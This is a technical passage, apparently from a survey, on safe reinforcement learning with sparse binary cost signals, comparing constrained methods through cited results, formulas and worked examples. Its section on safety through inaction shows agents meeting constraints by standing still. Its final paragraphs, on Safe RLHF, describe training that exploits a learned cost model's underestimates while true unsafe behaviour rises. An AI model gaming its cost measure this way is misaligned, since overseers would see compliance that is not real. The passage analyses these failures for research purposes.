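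P3O exceeded its budget at every level on two tasks with graded costs, so a binary signal cannot explain why it does so. Its fixed penalty weight κ is a more likely cause. P3O stays within budget only if κ exceeds the slope of the frontier, and apart from Precipice Plunge, P3O exceeded its budget on the tasks with the steepest slopes. In Precipice Plunge, the agent descends a cave and takes damage from long falls. One big leap can use up much of the budget, so an average slope is a poor measure of the choice the agent faces.

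This explanation is uncertain because HASARD's list of settings gives no κ and the case study does not mention one. Tomilin and colleagues also describe P3O as a mixture of off-policy corrections and a "dual-clip" objective. This does not match the method Zhang and colleagues proposed, so HASARD's implementation may differ from the original.

Tests by Wagner and colleagues give a third comparison, with binary costs, a budget of zero and κ = 10. On the harder goal task with the Car robot, P3O again had a lower reward and a lower cost than LPPO (0.73 and 40, compared with 2.6 and 54). This difference could arise because LPPO's multiplier, λ, rises slowly, which gives LPPO time to learn the task before the penalty becomes severe. λ started at 0.001 and could rise by about 0.035 per update, so it needed at least 285 of the 1,000 updates to reach P3O's final penalty weight. HASARD's agents trained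 for 25 times as many steps, which gave λ much longer to settle.

The ranking of methods still varies when most costs are binary. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe methods, including LPPO and P3O, on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost budget of 25, and found that none was best throughout. Costs were binary for speeding, leaving the permitted region and touching the ground with a restricted limb, and graded for entering hazard regions or rising too high.

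### Policies that are safe because they do little

Adding a safety constraint can reduce task success only slightly. Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to drive to a target position among fixed obstacles. PPO reached the target in 96.25% of test tasks and collided in 3.75%. Lagrangian PPO (LPPO) reached it in 94.5% and collided in 3.5%. On successful drives, LPPO's minimum distance from obstacles averaged 0.67 metres, compared with 0.61 for PPO.

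The remaining 2% of LPPO's tasks ended with neither success nor a collision. Angulo and colleagues explain that the car sometimes stopped abruptly when it would otherwise have hit something, but LPPO's collision rate was only 0.25 percentage points lower. If there were 400 test tasks, the smallest number that fits all these percentages, LPPO had one fewer collision and eight tasks that ended in a stop. Most of those stops cannot have reduced the collision count.

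This test provides little evidence about binary costs, because the cost was the car's speed whenever the car was within half a metre of an obstacle. The constraint also limited fast driving near obstacles rather than collisions directly, so LPPO could satisfy it by slowing down, without learning to avoid more crashes.

Average reward can hide how little an agent does. In the running example, the robot's reward for progress cancels out if it drives toward the goal and back, so a robot that wanders earns about as much as one that never moves. An average reward of 10 could come from a robot that earns 10 in every episode, or from one that earns 20 in half its episodes and stands still in the others.

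Walking robots can earn a substantial reward by standing still. The usual Hopper reward includes 1 point for each step the robot stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000. In Wagner and colleagues' tests on Hopper, CPO had no violations and earned a reward of 880, which does not show that the robot learned to hop forward safely.

Agents became almost completely inactive when Tomilin and colleagues set HASARD's budget to zero and made violations end the episode or erase the agent's progress. On Remedy Rush, LPPO earned 0.01, compared with 18.1 for unconstrained PPO. LPPO learned a useful safe policy only on Precipice Plunge, where it climbed down the cave without falling.

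A different training schedule can remove some excessive caution without changing the constraint or the cost. In another HASARD experiment, Tomilin and colleagues compared two ways of training PID agents for the hardest level of Remedy Rush. Agents that spent all 300 million steps on that level earned a reward of 6.7. Agents that spent 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn earned 18.8, with an average cost of 4.9, within the budget of 5. Much of the original shortfall in reward therefore came from the difficulty of learning the task under a penalty from the start.

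#### Scoring safety and success together

In December 2025, Wagner and colleagues presented SB-TRPO, an algorithm for tasks in which any violation is unacceptable. At each update, it estimates the largest cost reduction possible without moving too far from the current policy. It then requires only a fraction of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward.

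They score N test episodes with two measures:

safety probability = (1/N) Σ 1[C_i = 0]

safe reward = (1/N) Σ R_i · 1[C_i = 0]

R_i and C_i are the total reward and cost of episode i, and the bracket equals 1 if the episode had no violation and 0 otherwise. An episode with even one unsafe step therefore adds nothing to the safe reward. The table gives the results for the Car robot on the harder goal task.

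| Method | Safety probability | Safe reward | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.66 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 18 |
| LPPO | 0.45 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 54 |
| P3O | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 40 |
| RCPO | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 16 |
| C-TRPO | 0.89 | −1.9 | −2.1 | 8.5 |

LPPO had the highest average reward, but more than half its episodes had a violation. C-TRPO had the highest safety probability. In recordings of C-TRPO, the robot mostly avoided the area with the goals and hazards.

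Safety probability and safe reward have to be read together. A robot that never moves has a safety probability of 1 and a safe reward of 0. A robot that reaches many goals but touches a hazard once in every episode scores 0 on both. Safe reward also counts an unsafe episode's reward as 0, so a crash is no worse than standing still and improves the score if the episode's reward was negative. Neither measure counts the goals reached. Marchesini and colleagues' navigation tests showed that a method with a low total cost can still have a high cost per goal.

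Every method in the table earned only a small fraction of the reward available without a constraint. In OmniSafe's benchmark, unconstrained PPO earned 29.9 on the same task, about 14 times as much as SB-TRPO. Much of this gap may be unavoidable with a zero budget, but nobody knows the highest return possible on this task without violations.

Wagner and colleagues also raised the budget to 15 for four of the older methods. On the Point robot's harder goal task, RCPO's safe reward rose from about 0 to 1.0, while its safety probability fell from 0.85 to 0.71. On the Swimmer robot with a speed limit, both of RCPO's scores fell to zero because the robot now broke the speed limit at least once in every episode. These scores suit a rule that allows no violations, but they penalize an agent for violations that its budget permits.

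*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), another zero-budget benchmark, divides each method's reward and cost by those of an unconstrained agent. In its experiments, Lagrangian methods gave up a lot of reward for safety on robots with many joints. CPO and a related method kept more of the reward but had more violations and struggled to reach zero.

### Making success the constraint

A designer can also reverse the problem by requiring a minimum level of success and minimising the cost. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, solve

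minimise J_C(π) subject to J_R(π) ≥ R_min.

The multiplier λ now applies to the reward. It rises while the agent earns less than R_min and falls once the agent earns more. An agent that stands still has a low cost but violates the constraint. If the frontier rises steadily, both formulations can reach the same policies. In the two-route example, requiring a return of at least 4 gives the same policy as limiting the cost to 1.

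Bohez and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk at a minimum speed while using as little power as possible. For comparison, they trained agents with fixed penalties on power and no extra reward for exceeding the target speed. At a target of 0.5 metres per second, the robot trained with the highest penalty stood still and used 61 watts. With the next highest penalty, a third as large, it walked at 0.63 metres per second and used 251 watts. When success at reaching the target speed was the constraint, it walked at 0.55 metres per second and used 143 watts.

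With the basic method, which uses a single multiplier, the agent still oscillated between walking too slowly and too fast. It followed the target more closely when a neural network predicted a separate multiplier for each state. The reversed problem therefore has some of the same control difficulties as LPPO.

Power is a dense cost, but the team also used a binary signal on a real robot arm. The arm had to move a cube to a target position while keeping it visible to a camera for 95% of the time. The constrained quantity was a visibility signal, which was 1 when the camera detected the cube and 0 otherwise. The arm met the visibility requirement after about 200 training steps and then learned to reach the target without losing visibility. It did not have to learn from rare accidents, because the agent received the signal at every step and the obstacles were always in the same places.

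In the running example, a designer might require ten goals per episode and minimize the steps spent in contact. The multiplier would then depend on how many goals the robot reaches, which is easier to measure in a small batch than rare collisions are. But the cost critic would still have to learn from the indicator, and nothing would cap the number of collisions. If the robot cannot reach ten goals, λ keeps rising until the cost hardly matters, and the robot learns to drive recklessly.

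## Replacing the indicator with a denser cost

The main objection to replacing an indicator cost is that it changes what the budget limits. A budget of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps per episode under the indicator, but under a distance-based cost it allows 25 units of nearness, and the designer cannot tell before training how many collisions that permits. A replacement has to give the learner information between collisions while keeping the budget interpretable to the designer.

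### Margins around obstacles

The simplest denser cost charges the robot for coming close. If x is the distance to the nearest obstacle and m is the width of a margin, the cost

c_m = max(0, 1 − x/m)

is 1 on contact and falls steadily to 0 at the edge of the margin. A closer pass costs more even if the robot touches nothing, so the learner can compare near misses without waiting for a collision. Like the ramp in the one-action example, this cost stays informative when violations are rare.

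The margin cost is never smaller than the indicator, so keeping its total within 25 also keeps the number of contact steps within 25. But a robot can exceed this limit without touching anything. If it passes ten obstacles per episode, spends 20 steps inside the margin each time, and incurs an average cost of 0.3 on each of those steps, its total is 60. Enforcing the limit can therefore make the robot too cautious, as happened with the wide hand-made margin in *AutoCost*.

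A designer can reduce the excess by adding a small multiple of the margin cost to the indicator. With a multiple of 0.05, the same careful robot accumulates a cost of 3 instead of 60, so a budget of 25 still mostly limits contact. But the closest near miss now has only a twentieth of the cost of a step of contact, so the signal is weak compared with the reward.

Another option is to let the margin cost direct the policy while the indicator's total updates the multiplier λ. This is the same division of labour as RCPO's guiding penalty. At convergence the budget again limits contact, but the policy may not be the best one within it. Suppose the robot has three routes and a budget of 1 contact step:

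| Route | Reward | Contact steps | Margin cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Narrow gap | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Wide detour | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and the gap otherwise, for a reward of 8.5. When the policy is trained with the margin cost, the gap is always worse than the fast route, which has more reward and a lower margin cost. The multiplier settles at 0.8, where the fast route and the detour are equally good. The robot mixes those two routes, meets the contact budget exactly and earns a reward of 4.

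### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by charging for changes in danger. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ(s), higher where a collision is more likely, and trains on

c̃ = c(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Moving toward danger adds to the cost and moving away subtracts from it. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions are

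Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0),

because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. The first term on the right disappears if the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, or if the episode is long enough for γ^T to be negligible. The shaped cost return is then

J̃_C = J_C − E[Φ(s_0)].

The policy does not affect where episodes start, so E[Φ(s_0)] is the same for every policy. The original constraint J_C ≤ d therefore holds exactly when J̃_C ≤ d − E[Φ(s_0)]. If the average starting potential is 2, a budget of 25 becomes 23. Keeping the budget at 25 would loosen the original constraint by 2.

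Like the distance-change cost in *AutoCost*, the additions are useless on their own. Without the original cost c, their discounted total is −E[Φ(s_0)] whatever the robot does, so either every policy meets the constraint or none does.

#### What shaping can and cannot speed up

Shaping helps only before the cost critic is accurate. Learning the shaped values from zero is equivalent to learning the original values from an initial guess of Φ, so a good potential starts the critic closer to the true values. Once the critic is accurate, shaping adds no information, because it lowers the value of a state and the value of every action in that state by the same Φ(s), which leaves the cost advantages unchanged.

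In the earlier example, steering left reduced the expected number of further contact steps from 0.3 to 0.1. If the designer uses these numbers as potentials and γ = 0.99, the shaped cost of that step is 0.099 − 0.3 = −0.201. The robot immediately gets credit for steering away, even in an episode without a collision and before the critic has learned anything about the pillar.

The head start requires a method that scores actions over a few steps and uses a critic to estimate the rest. If a method scores each action by the whole rest of the episode, shaping only subtracts Φ(s_t) from that score, so it acts as a baseline. An episode without contact then still gives no information about which actions avoided danger. PPO usually falls between these cases because it combines scores over several horizons.

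Undiscounted measurement causes another difficulty. Safety Gym experiments usually compare the budget with a plain sum, while the critic uses γ < 1. The plain sum of the additions is

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) − (1 − γ) Σ Φ(s_t),

with the last sum running from step 1 to step T. At γ = 0.99, a robot that spends 1,000 steps at an average potential of 0.5 has its measured cost reduced by 5, while one that stays on open floor at potential 0 gets no such reduction. The measurement would favour the robot that lingers near danger. Updating λ from the original indicator and using the shaped cost only for the critic avoids this, and the budget then needs no shift. In contrast to the margin cost, the shaped cost leaves the ideal policy for each λ unchanged.

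Some rules suggest a potential directly. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, write safety rules as automata and note that reward shaping can speed up learning over them. In one of their tests, on the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The indicator stays at 0 until the deadline passes. A potential of k/30 after k steps would warn the agent more strongly as the deadline approached. A bad potential also leaves the ideal policy unchanged, but the critic has to unlearn it, so training can be slower than with the plain indicator.

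### Penalties that start before the budget is reached

Some methods keep the indicator and start penalizing it while the policy is still within budget. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, call their version a permeable barrier. They replace P3O's max(0, X), where X is the estimated excess cost, with the smooth function

(1/β) ln(1 + e^{βX}).

The weight on cost, as a fraction of its full value, is then 1/(1 + e^{−βX}). In Dey and colleagues' test on a humanoid robot, β = 10 worked best. With that value, a budget of 25 and γ = 0.99, the weight at the start of an update is 50% of its full value when the measured cost is 25, 27% at 15, and 8% at 0. P3O would apply no penalty at 15 and the full penalty just above 25. Dey and colleagues also adjust the size of the penalty during training, using the same rule LPPO uses for λ.

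Smoothing provably changes the optimal value by at most m ln(2)/β, where m is the number of constraints. The proof limits how much worse the penalized solution can be, but not how far it exceeds the budget. In practice, satisfying the constraints depends on the adjustable penalty becoming large enough.

The table gives average rewards, and average costs in brackets, on four Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 25. Dey and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested the policies for 128 episodes.

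| Task | LPPO | P3O | P2BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 15 (20) | 6.2 (28) | 12 (27) |
| Car robot, goal | 14 (21) | 10 (19) | 15 (22) |
| Point robot, buttons | 4.2 (26) | 1.1 (17) | 3.8 (24) |
| Car robot, buttons | 0.7 (41) | −1.9 (23) | −0.2 (24) |

P2BPO earned more reward than P3O on all four tasks from the same cost signal. This supports the idea that P3O's penalty reduces its reward, but P2BPO changes both the shape and the size of the penalty, and the comparison does not separate their effects. P2BPO improved little on LPPO. On the Point robot's goal task, LPPO earned more reward at a lower cost, and P2BPO slightly exceeded the cost budget.

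Dey and colleagues rate P2BPO the best method within budget on seven of their eight tasks. On one of the seven, the Car robot's button task, its reward was below zero, but it ranked first because the only other method within budget earned even less.

#### A barrier that depends on the remaining budget

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a logarithmic barrier. If the policy's estimated cost is g below the budget, the weight on cost is

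1/(τg), up to a maximum of τ.

The setting τ controls how suddenly the penalty appears. At τ = 5, the weight is 0.02 with 10 units of budget left, 0.2 with one unit left and 5 with 0.04 units left. It then stays at 5, even when the cost exceeds the budget.

In the two-route example, the best policy has a cost of 1 and a reward of 4, while this barrier leads to a cost of 0.9 and a reward of 3.8. The lost reward of 0.2 equals 1/τ, the most that Yang and colleagues' bound allows for one constraint before it adds a term for their exploration bonus. A larger τ reduces this loss but makes the penalty steeper near the budget. If τ is below 2, the optimal multiplier in this example, the maximum weight is too small and the robot always takes the fast route.

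The exploration bonus applies only near the budget and grows with the absolute value of an action's cost advantage. It is meant to steer exploration toward actions that affect the constraint. But because it doesn't depend on the sign of the advantage, an action that raises future cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount, so any preference between them has to come from the rest of the objective.

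Yang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with speed limits, using six seeds. It finished within budget on all four, while a Lagrangian method with a trust region exceeded the budget on three. Its average rewards were also higher (3,572 against 2,785 on Walker, for example), but the 95% intervals overlap on every robot. The budgets ranged from 250 to 465, half the cost of an unconstrained agent, so these tests provide little evidence about rare violations.

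The barrier depends on the remaining budget, which is hard to measure when violations are rare. Suppose the budget is 1 collision per episode, the policy averages 0.8 collisions, and each batch has 20 episodes. The true remaining budget is 0.2, so the correct weight at τ = 5 is 1. If collisions follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of the measured cost is also 0.2. Underestimating the cost by one standard error halves the weight, and overestimating it by the same amount raises the weight to its maximum of 5.

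#### Near the budget or near an obstacle

How close a policy is to its budget depends on its average cost, not on how close the robot currently is to danger. A robot that clears every pillar by a centimetre has a cost of 0 and its whole budget left. Early penalties therefore give cost a small weight, and that weight multiplies a cost advantage that is also estimated to be near zero, because the critic was trained on zeros. A robot that has nearly used up its budget gets a large penalty even when it is crossing an empty floor.

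An early penalty therefore makes better use of the indicator's information but adds none. Apart from creating a safety margin, it does not change what the budget means. It suits agents that repeatedly exceed a budget they can measure well, but does little for agents that cannot recognize when they are approaching danger.

### Carrying the worst moment backward

Reachability methods, which come from control theory, replace the sum of future costs with the worst moment ahead. Let h(s) measure how far the robot is inside an unsafe region, with negative values outside. For a circular hazard, h is the circle's radius minus the robot's distance from its centre. If the future is certain, the value of a state is

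V_h(s) = max( h(s), V_h(s′) ).

Because the value is not discounted, a robot on course to clear the hazard by one centimetre has a value of −0.01 metres throughout its approach, and one on course to clear it by a metre has a value of −1 metre. The value therefore distinguishes a near miss from a wide pass.

The matching constraint, V_h(s_0) ≤ 0, forbids any violation. It cannot express a budget of 25, because a maximum does not measure how often violations occur. It is also ambiguous when outcomes are random. If the worst margin is −1 in 99 episodes and +0.5 in one, the average is −0.985, which meets the constraint even though 1% of episodes contain a violation.

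In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) also find that the maximum is a weak training signal. Suppose a robot enters three hazards to depths of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 metres. If it learns to avoid the last two, its worst depth is still 0.3, so the value at the start does not improve. A policy can also add any number of shallower violations without raising the maximum. Their formulation sets h to 0 in every safe state, so it does not distinguish near misses from other safe states either.

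#### The probability of a violation

Ganai and colleagues' method, RESPO, carries back the indicator instead. A network p(s) learns from the target

max( indicator of a violation in s, γ p(s′) ),

and estimates the probability that a violation will follow even under a very safe policy. The estimate determines how the policy balances reward and cost. The reward has weight 1 − p, and the cost has weight λ(1 − p) + p. With λ = 2, a state with p = 0 gives cost twice the weight of reward. At p = 0.9, where a violation is almost unavoidable, the weights are 1.1 and 0.1, so the policy concentrates on limiting the damage and returning to safety.

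RESPO is designed to achieve zero violations wherever possible. Costs from states with a high p raise the multiplier λ less, so with a zero budget λ grows more slowly but still cannot fall.

In an ablation, LPPO with a budget of zero had few violations and a reward close to zero, while RESPO earned much more reward and kept costs low. Replacing RESPO's discounted sum of costs with the worst future violation led to very high total costs. RESPO's advantage therefore seems to come from both choosing when to apply the constraint and using an ordinary cost critic.

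The network p shares the indicator's weakness, because its targets are zero until the agent has encountered violations. When its learning rate was too high, its predictions reflected the current policy instead of a safe one. When the rate was too low, λ could become very large before p was useful. Both problems made the agents overly cautious and reduced reward.

#### Reaching the goal with a safety flag

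So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, apply reachability to the whole task. The agent must reach a goal, avoid an unsafe region and spend as little effort as possible, where effort usually means energy. Their method, RC-PPO, adds two numbers to the robot's state. The flag y is −1 until the robot first enters the unsafe region and 1 from then on. The allowance z starts at a chosen amount and falls by the effort spent on each step. At every step, the method computes

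ĝ = max( g(x), C·y, −z ),

where g(x) is zero or less at the goal and positive elsewhere, and C is a positive constant. The result is zero or less only if the robot is at the goal, has never been unsafe and has not overspent its allowance. The value of a policy is the lowest ĝ it reaches at any time. RC-PPO trains one policy for a range of allowances and then searches for the smallest allowance that still succeeds.

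Only the distance to the goal is dense here. Danger is a binary flag, so passing a pillar by a centimetre gives the same result as passing it by a metre. As So and colleagues also acknowledge, a safe failure and an unsafe one can have the same value. If g is the distance to the goal in metres, a robot that stops half a metre short scores 0.5, and so does one that gets equally close and then crashes, because the value is the smallest g reached before the crash.

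With sparse rewards, RC-PPO reached the goal safely more often than every comparison method on all the benchmark tasks. When the other methods received distance-based rewards, the best of them succeeded about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO used up to 57% less effort. RC-PPO also outperformed ordinary PPO with every combination of weights tried in a large search. These results support treating the goal as a requirement, but they do not test a denser safety cost.

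#### When the outcome is uncertain

RC-PPO's theory assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption and require a minimum probability p of reaching the goal without a violation. Their value function satisfies

V(x) = max( h(x), min( g(x), γ E[V(x′)] ) ).

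Here h is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, and g is −M at the goal and positive elsewhere. If V(x) is negative, −V(x)/M is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of success. Discounting makes this bound very loose. At γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 100 steps has a bound of only 0.37.

Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average discount over successful episodes. The corrected number is closer to the true probability but no longer guaranteed. In their main experiments they set p to 0.5, and the simulated hopping robot reached the goal safely in 94% of episodes, so p works more as a control on caution than as a prediction of the success rate. With p = 0 the robot hardly moved, and values of 0.8 or more greatly increased effort for little extra success.

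One of their ablations isolates the effect of signal density by comparing their value function with an earlier one that is informative only at the goal. Both used the same correction and number of training iterations.

| Task | Signal only at the goal | Denser goal signal |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 44% | 80% |
| Hopper | 32% | 94% |
| Point robot, goal | 45% | 78% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47% | 88% |

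The denser signal roughly doubled or tripled the rate of safe success. But the change added information about progress toward the goal, while the danger signal remained binary in both versions. The comparison therefore shows how much a sparse signal can hurt task success, but not whether the collision indicator is a problem.

#### A separate policy for safety

Goodall and Belardinelli also keep a binary label, but they remove discounting before the first violation, so early and late violations count equally and the cost value is proportional to the probability of ever violating the rule. They train a backup policy solely to minimise this probability. A second policy pursues the reward, and the backup takes over whenever the proposed action is too risky. If the risk estimates are correct and the per-step risk limits sum to at most ε, the agent violates the rule with probability at most ε.

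When the method knew the exact transition probabilities, it met or nearly met its targets. On a small version of Pacman it was safe in 99.7% of episodes against a target of 99%, with an average return of 0.995. On a media streaming task it was safe in 95.1% against a target of 96%, which is within the margin of error.

An agent without this knowledge has to estimate the risks from experience. Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee for an estimated model requires the agent to visit every state-action pair a number of times that grows with (H/ε′)², where H is the number of future steps checked and ε′ is the tolerated error. For 30 steps and an error of 0.01, this factor alone is 9 million. The method preserves the meaning of the safety label very well, but its general guarantee does not ensure that the agent can learn about rare failures from little experience.

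### Restarting near past violations

The agent can also get more information from the indicator if it visits dangerous situations more often. Marzari and colleagues do this with ε-retrain. When the agent violates a rule, the method builds a small region around the state just before the violation, for example by allowing each sensor reading to vary by 0.05. It merges similar regions and starts each new episode from one of them with probability ε, or from an ordinary starting state otherwise. ε decreases during training.

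In the earlier example, the robot collided in 1% of episodes, so 74% of batches of 30 episodes contained no collision. If half the episodes in each batch start near a past collision and 20% of those end in another, only 3% of batches contain none. The cost critic then gets many more nonzero targets, and they come from the situations where accurate cost estimates matter most.

The measured cost return changes, although the definition of a violation stays the same. In this example, half the episodes have dangerous starts, which raises the average from 0.01 to 0.105 collisions per episode. If the budget is 0.01, LPPO would increase λ even though the robot meets the budget from ordinary starts. Updating λ from ordinary episodes only would preserve the budget's meaning but leave a smaller sample. The mismatch shrinks as ε decreases.

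Marzari and colleagues tested the method with LPPO in 50 runs per task. The table gives the share of training steps on which the agents violated their constraints.

| Task | LPPO | LPPO with ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, speed limit | 57% | 4% |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 33% | 0% |
| Robot navigation | 46% | 44% |
| Power grid | 44% | 59% |

All the agents met their limits by the end of training. On the two speed tasks, ordinary LPPO earned more reward by the end, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to its violations allowing wider exploration. In navigation, the retrained agents had similar costs and learned to navigate better. This fits the idea that LPPO loses some task success because its training includes too few informative collisions, though the new starting states also gave the agents extra practice at driving around obstacles.

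A formal check of the navigation policies supports the safety benefit of ε-retrain. In three regions where collisions had occurred, LPPO would have chosen a colliding action in 0.013%, 0.05% and 0.1% of states, compared with 0.006%, 0% and 0.012% with ε-retrain.

On the power grid, restarting from an unstable state led to more violations during training, although the agents eventually managed the grid better than those trained with the ordinary Lagrangian methods. In such a system, a state close to a violation is not necessarily dangerous, so Marzari and colleagues restarted the grid from exact past states. The method needs a simulator that can start from a chosen state, which rules out most training on physical robots.

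### Learning a cost from verdicts on whole episodes

When nobody can label the unsafe step but a person can judge the whole episode, a learned model can turn that judgment into a denser cost. The method in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* does this without changing an episode's total cost, so an undiscounted budget still means the same thing on the labelled episodes.

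Moving cost to earlier steps raises the discounted total, because earlier costs are discounted less. If the model moves half of a violation's cost 50 steps earlier, the total rises by about a third at γ = 0.99. The model can also assign cost to the wrong steps while keeping the total correct. For instance, if unsafe drivers in the recordings often changed lanes, it may assign cost to harmless lane changes.

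Comparisons between episodes are another source of labels. A common model gives each episode a cost C and sets the probability that people judge episode A to be worse than episode B at

1/(1 + e^{−(C(A) − C(B))}).

The fit to the judgments depends only on the difference between the costs, so adding 100 to every cost leaves it unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine which episodes are acceptable or what a budget of 0 would mean. The designer also needs some absolute labels.

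*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains language models using human comparisons of which of two answers is more harmful, along with labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe. A cost model learns from both to give the more harmful answer a higher cost, and to give unsafe answers positive costs and safe answers negative ones. Every answer therefore gets a graded cost, even though the safety labels are binary. A separate model scores helpfulness, and the language model is trained to be helpful with a Lagrange multiplier on the average cost.

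Zero now separates safe answers from unsafe ones, but a limit on the average cost does not cap the share of unsafe answers, because very safe answers can offset them. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which meets a limit of 0 even though one answer in ten is unsafe. This offsetting cannot happen with an indicator because its lowest value is 0. Counting the answers with positive costs would measure the failure rate again, but it would also turn the cost back into an indicator.

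Errors in the learned cost create a further risk, because training favours behaviour whose cost the model underestimates. Training can also favour actions whose cost a critic underestimates, but the critic is eventually trained on the real collisions, which can correct the error. The learned cost model stays wrong until someone labels the new behaviour, and until then the measured cost can stay within budget while the true rate of unsafe behaviour rises.
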